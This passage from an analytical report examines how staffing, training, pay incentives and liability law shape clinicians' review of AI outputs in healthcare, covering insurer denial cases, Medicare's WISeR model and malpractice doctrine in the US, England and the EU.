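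General courses on AI are unlikely to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even after AI literacy training. Training on the particular tool's known failures is more promising, though nobody has shown that it works better. At Duke, such a session could cover the false alarms in chronic lung disease, the alerts that seemed to follow blood cultures, and the septic patients the model had missed. Several of the emergency doctors asked for similar training, with feedback on the cases that Sepsis Watch had caught and they had not. The people who receive a reviewer's calls need training as well. Duke trained its nurses extensively in person but informed the doctors through faculty meetings and email, which may help explain why the doctors were suspicious when the nurses called.

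The research gives employers little help in choosing a method. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* (Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) covers 38 studies of AI and the nursing workforce, but only two were randomised or quasi-experimental. Much of the rest relied on opinions, simulations, prototypes or single sites.

Regular sessions without AI are the obvious remedy for lost skill, but patients in those sessions go without the AI's help. If the colonoscopy trial is a guide, switching the software off for 100 patients means doctors will find adenomas in about 14 fewer of them. Practising on stored images and old cases is therefore better where the task allows it. Colonoscopy recordings let doctors practise spotting adenomas but not handling the instrument. Clinicians can also finish their own reading before the AI result appears, as the English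 chest X-ray programme requires. They then practise on every case and every patient still gets the AI, though clinicians must spend the time to read each case in full.

All of this needs protected time, because clinicians who have to fit training around a full list will miss it, as some staff in the English programme did. One hour a week for each of ten full-time reviewers is ten hours, or a quarter of a post on a 40-hour week. If the deployer doesn't fund this, the reviewers will have ten fewer hours a week for checking.

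## Setting targets and pay so that they do not defeat the review

A reviewer who has the time, skill and authority to reject an AI's output may still lose income or miss a target by doing so. The employer's pay scheme therefore needs the same scrutiny as the staffing plan.

### How pay and targets reach the reviewer

A fee per case gives reviewers a financial reason to check less carefully. Suppose a reviewer earns $20 a case and, as in the staffing example, takes ten minutes for a proper check and another ten for an override. Agreeing with the AI after a proper check then earns $120 an hour, and overriding it earns $60. A five-minute confirmation, as in Xiao's model, earns $240. Fees help keep queues short, and many clinicians will check carefully anyway, but this scheme rewards accepting the AI's output and pays least per hour when the reviewer finds a problem.

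Many US employers pay doctors by relative value units. Medicare assigns each billable service a number of units, some of which represent the physician's work. For most services, the number depends on the type of service, not the time spent on a particular patient. A radiologist earns the same units for signing an AI-drafted X-ray report as for rewriting it, so this scheme also rewards accepting the draft. Review that leads to no bill, which can include reading and discarding an AI-drafted message, typically earns nothing.

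A salary removes the direct penalty for slow work, but a throughput target can bring it back. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists reported the same 50 chest X-rays with and without software that suggested text. The suggestions cut writing time by an average of 7.8%, which could be due to chance, but by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted many of them. Report quality stayed about the same, so there was no sign that accepting suggestions did harm. But if a manager based everyone's target on the fastest users' times, the other radiologists would have to accept more suggestions to keep up.

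A bonus rewards what the employer counts. A bonus for volume works like a fee per case, but the incentive to rush is stronger near the threshold. A reviewer who is ten cases short on the last day of the quarter can earn the whole bonus by hurrying ten checks. A bonus for using the AI rewards accepting its drafts if the employer counts accepted drafts as use. To reward checking, the employer has to audit a sample of cases and pay for correct decisions, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI.

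Penalties for departing from the algorithm discourage overrides most directly. Modi describes organisations that track override rates and use compliance dashboards to monitor departures from AI recommendations. In some of them, clinicians feel they must justify ignoring the AI more than following it, so following it can seem safer. Fear of legal blame can have the same effect. Managers have good reason to look at overrides, since a cluster of them may reveal a faulty model or a clinician who ignores sound advice, but problems start when a low override rate becomes a goal.

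A salary without a volume target pays reviewers the same whether they check the AI's output or just accept it. But it doesn't relieve the pressure of a visible queue, and it gives a department little protection against reviewers who are simply slow.

### What faster work has gained

Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in the Chicago area, gave some of its radiologists AI-drafted reports for ordinary X-rays. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that these radiologists reported with a draft, between November 2023 and April 2024, to 11,980 that they had reported before they began using drafts. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. The estimate is imprecise, since the saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts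 showed no such improvement, which counts against a general speed-up across the hospital. But the hospital did not randomise anyone, and radiologists had to select the draft template, so they may have used it where they expected it to help.

The radiologists edited the AI's drafts before signing them. For the median chest X-ray, the words they added, deleted or replaced came to 31% of the draft's length, and for other X-rays the figure was 63%. Some of those edits will have been stylistic. Colleagues who rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. Those corrections include only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a sample of 800 could miss a small increase in serious errors.

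A radiologist can document 19 reports an hour at 189 seconds each, and between 22 and 23 at 160 seconds. If a manager raises the hourly target by three or four reports, the radiologist has to spend all the saved time on extra reports. If the target stays the same, the radiologist has another 29 seconds for each film. Huang and colleagues report a total saving of just over 63 hours, but their listed outcomes are documentation time, report quality and the detection of collapsed lungs. They do not include the number of films per day, the length of the shift or how closely radiologists looked at the images.

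The study does not establish Northwestern Medicine's claim that the saved time let radiologists deliver diagnoses faster, especially for urgent conditions. The study's software for flagging collapsed lungs produced a warning a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The gap is promising, but no clinician saw the software's warnings during the study. For CT scans, Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a conference presentation by Huang on 52,230 CT studies, in which AI drafts increased reporting efficiency by nearly a quarter.

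AI scribes have produced smaller time savings in everyday outpatient care. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied clinicians at five US academic health systems. According to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026), the study included 8,581 clinicians, of whom 21% adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopting a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

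A rough estimate from these figures suggests that most of the saved time went to seeing more patients. Clinicians at the five centres had about 20 visits a week, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. If each visit lasts 30 minutes, 20 visits take ten hours, over which the scribe saves about 17 minutes. The extra 0.49 visits take about 15 of those minutes. The proportion is the same for shorter or longer visits. The confidence interval for the extra visits is 0.17 to 0.81, or 5 to 24 minutes, so they could take less than a third of the saved time or more than all of it.

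There is little sign that the time saved by AI scribes shortened clinicians' workdays. Time in the record after hours did not change significantly, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). epocrates suggests that clinicians may have used the time for messages, test results and coordinating care, but this is an inference from the unchanged after-hours figure. The researchers did not assess the quality of the notes or patient outcomes, so it is unknown whether clinicians checked their notes more closely.

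Other studies show how much the measured time savings depend on the setting and the comparison. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), a retrospective study of 10,336 emergency visits, scribe use was associated with 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, a reduction of 28%. That would save 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients. A department could use that time to see perhaps one more patient or to check every note for another minute, but not both. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (2025) describes 3,442 physicians, among whom scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient. Colleagues without scribes also got faster, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The saving attributable to the scribe is therefore about 12 seconds per patient, but a hospital that looked only at scribe users would have counted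 30.

Some of the saved time does go to checking. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), a simulation of primary care visits, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2% with an AI scribe. The visits were not significantly shorter, and the clinicians spent additional time reviewing and editing the AI's notes. But they had no other patients waiting, so the simulation is a poor guide to what happens under a throughput target.

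Scribes may benefit clinicians in ways other than saving time. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which users of two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla, reported better well-being, and DAX users also reported a lower task load. Modi cites research in which burnout scores rose after the introduction of AI documentation and decision-support tools, even though each note took less time. The randomised trial is better evidence about scribes, while Modi's concern applies more to tools that add alerts and explanations. An employer who fills all the saved time with more appointments could lose the benefit that the trial found.

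### Insurers whose reviewers barely reviewed

The best-known examples of cursory human review come from health insurers. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical record. Software had already picked out the claims in which the test did not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

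Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests and that patients do not go without care because it takes place after treatment. A refusal after treatment is different from one in advance, though the patient may still have to pay the bill or appeal. The 1.2 seconds show that the doctors did not examine individual claims, but not whether pay, targets or the design of the software was the main cause.

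NaviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group, managed nursing home and rehabilitation stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the length an algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a case manager who thought a patient needed three more days would have had to miss the target to act on that judgement. UnitedHealth replied that the prediction was a guide to planning care and that the company did not use it to make coverage decisions. Even if that is true, a target tied to the prediction would give staff a reason to treat it as more than a guide.

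Patients sued both companies in 2023, and in early 2025 federal judges allowed parts of each suit to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a suit against a prominent, unnamed Medicare Advantage insurer in which the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90% of denials were overturned on appeal. If that figure is right, many denials were wrong, but it cannot be used as the error rate for all denials because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

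A US Senate subcommittee also examined these practices. Its October 2024 report, as Mondaq summarises it, concluded that predictive technology could increase automatic denials of costly care after a hospital stay, regardless of what the patient needed or the doctor thought. The subcommittee argued that its data suggested insurers were putting financial gain in place of medical judgement.

### Medicare's payments for denials

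In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing a scheme in which companies earn money when they refuse coverage. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 outpatient services in traditional Medicare, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. It applies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help decide whether each request meets Medicare's existing rules. A doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

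CMS has a real problem to solve because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them their own financial interest in providing more. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to a warning from the government's inspector general cited in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

The vendor's payment for each denial of a request follows a formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026):

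$$P = 0.25 \times B \times (1-d) \times q$$

B is Medicare's average spending in that region on visits that include the service. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to avoid paying the vendor for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier q is 1 for a vendor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 0.9 below that. When the vendor reviews a claim after treatment, the formula uses the actual spending avoided instead of B.

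With B at $2,000 and d at 10%, a denial earns the vendor $450 at the top quality level and $405 at the bottom, while an approval earns nothing. A vendor that fell from the top level to the bottom could make up the lost income with 11% more denials that qualify for payment. The quality score alone therefore does little to offset the incentive to deny. The law-firm guide *CMS Payment Model Navigator* calls the arrangement a departure from prior authorisation laws, which generally restrict payment based on coverage decisions.

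CMS argues that other safeguards discourage wrongful denials. Software alone may approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the vendor pays to process every resubmission but receives only one payment per patient for a given service. It receives no payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the denial, and after a successful appeal it must return any money it has already received. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that CMS audits decisions and may remove vendors that are often inaccurate.

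Together these are stronger than the quality score, because a vendor that denies carelessly risks extra work and the loss of its contract. But outside the audits, they depend on doctors and patients contesting the decision, and the vendor profits from a wrongful denial that nobody overturns. The Participant Guide also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review and no rule on how vendors pay or rank their clinicians, so a vendor could formally meet the requirement with the kind of review that ProPublica described at Cigna.

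The exemption programme creates another conflict of interest for vendors. Doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% approved can skip the reviews. The first exemptions are due in July 2026. Vendors may set a lower threshold but not a higher one. Their decisions determine which doctors reach 90%, but each exemption costs them potential income because they receive no payment for denying an exempt doctor's request. CMS's audits are the main protection against vendors denying requests to prevent exemptions.

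Use of the targeted services has fallen. Neprash and Barnett, in a research letter summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, use of steroid injections for back pain was 15.0% lower than the comparison predicted, and use of the other targeted services was 19.5% lower. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* notes that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the fall does not show CMS whether the reviews are working well or wrongly turning patients away.

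The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the programme. The records it published show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix, denied more than it approved. High denial rates do not prove that the decisions were wrong, since CMS chose services it considered prone to misuse and vendors may also deny requests for paperwork errors. The records of delays are more damaging, because vendors often missed the 72-hour standard and one request waited 83 days. CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix, and TechTarget reports that at least four of the six vendors received requests for information or for such plans.

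Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Automatic approval protected patients from wrongful denials but did nothing to stop waste. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that doctors in Washington state said the programme had moved work and costs onto their staff, who now had to request approvals and file appeals. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge, said in a statement that the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, according to the KFF Health News article that CBS News carried.

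The programme's future depends partly on Congress. Fu reports that the Government Accountability Office found in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before launching it. Becker's ASC's *Physicians vs. prior authorization* reports that a House committee voted in June to block its funding, but that vote did not have the force of law. Senate Republicans defeated a separate attempt to end the programme over the summer. CMS still plans to expand the programme.

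### Paying for the check

An employer can start by counting review as paid work. In the example of the $20 fee, an extra $20 for a documented override would pay for the second ten minutes, so reviewers would earn $120 an hour whether they accept or override the AI's output. The supplement should cover only the measured extra time, because a larger one would reward needless overrides as WISeR rewards denials. For salaried reviewers, the employer can subtract review time before setting a throughput target and give credit for drafts and alerts that they check and discard.

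The employer also has to decide how to use the time that AI saves. At Northwestern's average saving, 100 films free up about 49 minutes. In the staffing estimate for chest X-rays, settling 30 disagreements at four minutes each took two hours. The tools differ, but a department that used both would already have used up the 49 minutes before adding any films to its list. In a framework for managers, Modi recommends that hospitals consider reinvesting some of the gains in staffing, training or clinicians' well-being, but offers no trial of this proposal.

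Acceptance rates should stay out of individual targets because they are a poor measure of review quality. Suppose the AI is wrong in ten cases out of 100. One reviewer overrides those ten, and another overrides ten that were right. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but only the first has protected any patients. A target also does most harm when the AI gets worse. If its errors rise from five to 15 in 100, a perfect reviewer's acceptance rate drops from 95% to 85%, and a manager with a 90% target would reprimand the reviewer who caught the errors. The deployer should still collect override data to find faults in the tool. Modi proposes that organisations encourage questioning and let clinicians override without unnecessary paperwork, but does not test the effect.

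Rewarding justified overrides is harder, because someone has to decide which ones were justified. A colleague could examine a random sample of accepted and overridden cases without knowing what the reviewer or the AI had decided. The employer would then reward correct decisions of both kinds, for instance in an annual appraisal. Sampling only the overrides would make reviewers feel that disagreeing with the AI was an offence, and would miss the errors they let through. Another option is feedback to individual clinicians, which the Penda Health study in Kenya examined and which is part of measuring oversight.

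WISeR tests two related ideas in practice, lower pay for inaccurate decisions and repayment when an appeal succeeds. But CMS introduced both together with the 25% share, so we cannot tell from the fall in services whether either protects patients. The override supplement and the blind sample are based on reasoning rather than trial results, so a hospital that adopts them should treat them as an experiment.

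A large department could run such an experiment by introducing the new pay rules in some teams before others and comparing how many seeded errors each group misses. If reviewers initially miss two thirds of them, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, the department would need about 140 seeded errors under each pay scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to one half, and more if only a few reviewers take part.

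## Finding out who is liable when a reviewed AI output harms a patient

Fear of a lawsuit can sway a reviewer just as pay can, and how justified that fear is depends on what a court would do. In a hypothetical case, an AI tool marks a small shadow on a patient's chest X-ray as possible cancer. The radiologist looks at the spot, takes it for an old scar and reports the X-ray as normal. Ten months later, a CT scan shows lung cancer that has spread. The patient has three possible defendants: the radiologist, the hospital that employs the radiologist, and the outside developer that sold the hospital the tool.

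The starting point of negligence law in the US, England and Germany is that the patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances) and thereby caused the injury. Nobody will dispute that radiologists owe a duty to the patients whose images they read, so the argument will be about the other two points. A wrong reading does not settle either of them, since competent radiologists also mistake cancers for scars.

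The AI's flag strengthens the patient's case. In a missed-cancer case, the defence can often argue that the shadow was too faint for a reasonable reader to notice, but here the software detected it and the log shows when. The log also shows that the hospital had grounds to order a CT scan ten months earlier. The flag cannot prove that dismissing it was unreasonable, because the same tool may have marked dozens of harmless scars that month.

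### The claim in an American court

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that lay juries commonly decide the American malpractice cases that go to trial, after hearing experts hired by each side. The patient's expert would probably testify that a careful radiologist who saw a flag and a visible shadow would have recommended a CT scan. The defence expert would reply that many good radiologists would have called the shadow a scar and that the tool is often wrong. The jurors then choose the account of reasonable practice they find more convincing.

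The hospital may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong, because an employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many American radiologists belong to independent practices, which complicates a claim against the hospital, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist worked for it.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review lists unsafe deployment, weak training and failure to monitor as grounds for such a claim. Staffing records could then become evidence. If settling a disagreement with the AI takes four minutes and radiologists had 20 seconds, according to the log, the patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital made careful review impossible. The radiologist could make the same argument, but a heavy workload does not usually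 excuse a clinician from meeting the standard of care.

Suing the developer makes little sense in this case, because the tool found the cancer. A lawyer might still argue that the tool raised so many false alarms that radiologists stopped believing them. The patient would then have to show that a better design was feasible and would have changed the radiologist's mind.

The patient has more reason to sue the developer if the AI cleared the film and the radiologist agreed. Product liability, a producer's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product, can apply without proof of carelessness. But American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. The patient also has to identify a defect, which is hard without access to the model and its test data. Developers can also invoke the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a medical product must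 warn the doctor rather than the patient. If the manual warned that the tool misses some small cancers, the developer will argue that the radiologist was responsible for catching them.

Federal law blocks some claims. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most radiology AI has reached the market through a less strict review, in which the developer shows that the tool is substantially equivalent to an existing device. Under Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), most claims over these devices can still proceed. The main difficulty for a patient suing over a typical X-ray tool is therefore proving that it was defective.

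### England after the 2026 legal statement

In England, a judge would decide the case without a jury. NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians who use AI. The nearest thing to an official answer is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. It was published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by one of England's most senior judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended harms and is not legally binding, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Its overall theme is that established English law can deal with AI without a special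 framework.

A court would therefore judge the radiologist's decision by the test in Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects both cases to remain central when a clinician has used AI or chosen not to.

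If respected chest radiologists testify that they would have read the shadow as a scar, the defence has a good argument under Bolam. The patient would reply under Bolitho that dismissing a possible cancer is illogical when a quick scan could settle the question. Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority (1999), cited in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), gives that reply some support, because in that case even a small likelihood of serious harm made a decision not to refer a patient logically indefensible. The radiologist's use of the tool would also matter, since according to Clyde & Co, a professional who does not understand an AI tool, or does not properly oversee its output, is more likely to be found negligent.

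The patient would probably sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating organisation far more likely than claims against developers. The trust is vicariously liable for a radiologist it employs, but not for the AI, because software is not a legal person. It also owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it keeps even when it hands the work to someone else. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the legal statement's example of a trust that uses an outside developer's diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming a defect in the tool, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide.

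Liability is less clear when the AI is wrong and the clinician acted reasonably in relying on it. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no breach of duty, so the claim against the clinician fails and the patient has to claim against the developer. In an earlier article, *New world order*, the health lawyer Locke argues that a trust which uses an AI to read a mammogram should be responsible for the result as if a radiologist had read it. The trust would then be liable if the AI missed a cancer that a competent radiologist would have seen, even though no human was careless. Locke notes that no court appears to have considered the point. The non-delegable duty in the legal statement fits Locke's view well, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a negligent reading by a machine.

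English law gives that patient only limited help against the developer. Mandagere reports that a developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The patient would still have to prove negligence. A claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't require that proof, but the Act covers defective "products", and it is doubtful that software alone qualifies. Clyde & Co suggests that X-ray equipment with built-in AI might count while a chatbot would not. The result could therefore depend on how a hospital bought the software, which has little to do with how dangerous it was. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition of "product".

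A patient who proves negligence must also prove that it changed the outcome. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. The patient with the dismissed flag would face the same problem if the lung cancer was already likely to be fatal when the radiologist saw the film. Courts in many US states would award some damages for the lost chance itself.

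Missing records can help the patient's case. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's breach has made something hard to prove, an English court may judge the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The legal statement suggests applying this to a developer that should have recorded certain inputs, and to a professional who should have written down a decision about the reliability of an output. A radiologist's defence could therefore be weaker if they recorded no reason for dismissing the flag.

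NHS Resolution has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. These are only allegations, and a tool can appear in a patient's record without having contributed to the harm. Such claims may also be hard to count. *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* is a freedom of information request for yearly numbers of claims with software or AI as a primary cause, but NHS Resolution matched it to the much broader categories named in the title. If those are the closest ones available, a claim about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI might appear in the statistics as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

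Inquests may bring some of these cases to light sooner. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) expects AI to start appearing in coroners' decisions and in their reports on preventing future deaths. A coroner investigates how someone died and does not decide who is liable, but would want to know which version of the tool was running and how it influenced the care.

### What the new European directive changes

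The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A patient who sues under it must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

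This does little for the patient when the radiologist dismissed the AI's flag, because the tool worked. It could help a great deal if the AI cleared the film and the radiologist agreed. Under the directive, another party's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, so the developer could not defeat the claim by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. It might later try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

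An AI tool that a hospital began using in 2024 stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification, even through a software update, can bring it under the new ones. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool itself, outside the developer's control, can take on the manufacturer's liability. Anyone judging a European case will therefore need the tool's update history as well as its purchase date.

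Each country's own law still governs claims against the radiologist and the hospital. In Germany, the judge usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor fell below the standard of care. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. It would probably have done little for the patient with the dismissed flag. Berz notes that the proposal was based on the assumption that a clinician who acts on AI advice creates no special difficulty for liability law. Berz rejects this because clinicians may be unable to understand or question how the AI reached its result.

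A World Health Organization survey of its European region, which extends well beyond the EU, found in November 2025 that only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had standards for who is responsible when AI in health care makes an error. Becker's Hospital Review reports that legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to AI adoption in the region. Patients in the other countries can still sue under general negligence law, but neither they nor their doctors can be confident about how a court will divide the blame.

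### Whether a clinician has to defer to a more accurate machine

Berz argues that overruling an AI is not negligent in itself, even if the patient's lawyer proves that the AI detects lung cancer better than the average radiologist. A tool that performs well in tests may do worse on a hospital's own patients, and good average results can hide systematic errors for minority groups. More fundamentally, negligence depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, which the AI's better average performance does not establish.

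Berz accepts that a duty to use or rely on AI can arise, but only if a responsible institution has validated and endorsed the tool, and doctors have enough information to judge both the tool before they adopt it and each output when they use it.

Others expect the law to go further. Berz quotes Froomkin and colleagues (2019), who predicted that malpractice law will require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably superior. The UK legal statement similarly suggests that a radiologist who chooses not to use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours could be negligent if that choice does not withstand logical analysis.

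But a duty to use an AI tool does not imply a duty to obey it. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. This is a strong reason to use the AI, but it doesn't show that radiologists should obey it, since those in the trial were free to disagree. According to an interim analysis, the programme called back 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group for more tests and found cancer in about six, so about seven in ten recalls were false alarms even with radiologists weighing the AI's output.

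An AI can be more accurate than a radiologist and still be wrong most of the times it flags an X-ray. Suppose ten of 1,000 X-rays show cancer. The AI finds nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the X-rays without cancer, while a radiologist working alone finds seven and wrongly flags just as many. The AI therefore flags nine X-rays with cancer and about 50 without, so any one flag has only a 15% chance of being right. A radiologist who dismissed a flag with no other information would usually be correct.

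The same 15% also helps the patient's case, because it is far too high a risk to ignore when the disease may be fatal and a CT scan could settle the matter. English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of preventing it, and on that test, dismissing the shadow without a reason looks hard to defend. A radiologist who had found the same shadow, unchanged, on a film from five years before would have a much stronger defence, because cancer would then be far less likely. The defence depends on having such a reason, and the AI's average accuracy does not determine whether the radiologist had one.

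The hardest evidence for Berz's position comes from tasks in which doctors add little to the AI's performance. Sánchez describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Berz cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians were less than a quarter as accurate. Both results come from written cases, so neither proves that deferring to the AI would be safer with patients. But if a hospital found the same gap in its own cases, a clinician who habitually overruled the AI without giving a reason would be hard to defend.

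Berz is therefore right that disagreeing with a better machine is not automatically negligent, but a radiologist who can explain the disagreement is much better protected than one who cannot. English courts already expect doctors to explain departures from established protocols. Once a hospital has validated a tool and built it into its protocols, courts may also expect doctors to explain why they dismissed a flag. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2025) also raises the possibility that clinicians will have less obligation to second-guess a tool as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

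### How jurors and doctors judge the decision

Because courts have issued so few rulings, the best available evidence on blame comes from experiments with invented cases. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version involved no AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

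In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist used no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The share rose to nearly three quarters when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, and fell to half when the AI had missed it too. Compared with using no AI, agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little protection, and contradicting a correct one made participants much more likely to side with the patient.

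Participants judged radiologists less harshly when they were told about the AI's errors. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, some participants learned the false omission rate, which is the share of scans cleared by the AI that contained a bleed. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein says people who know the AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

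This reaction is sensible because a trial gives jurors a misleading sample. If a radiologist dismisses 100 flags and two turn out to be cancer, the 98 correct dismissals never reach a court. Jurors see only a case in which the AI was right. The AI's error rate gives them information about the cases they do not see, though the parties may well dispute whether a rate measured elsewhere applies to this hospital.

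Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI treatment advice that departs from standard care. To test this, Tobia and colleagues in 2021 asked US adults eligible for jury service to judge doctors' responses to AI advice. Participants judged a doctor more reasonable for accepting standard-care advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, accepting or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference to how reasonable they judged the doctor to be.

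Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German doctors, and analysed the answers of 2,808 people. Each read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

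| The doctor's decision | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The journal prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, an obvious slip for 6.07.)

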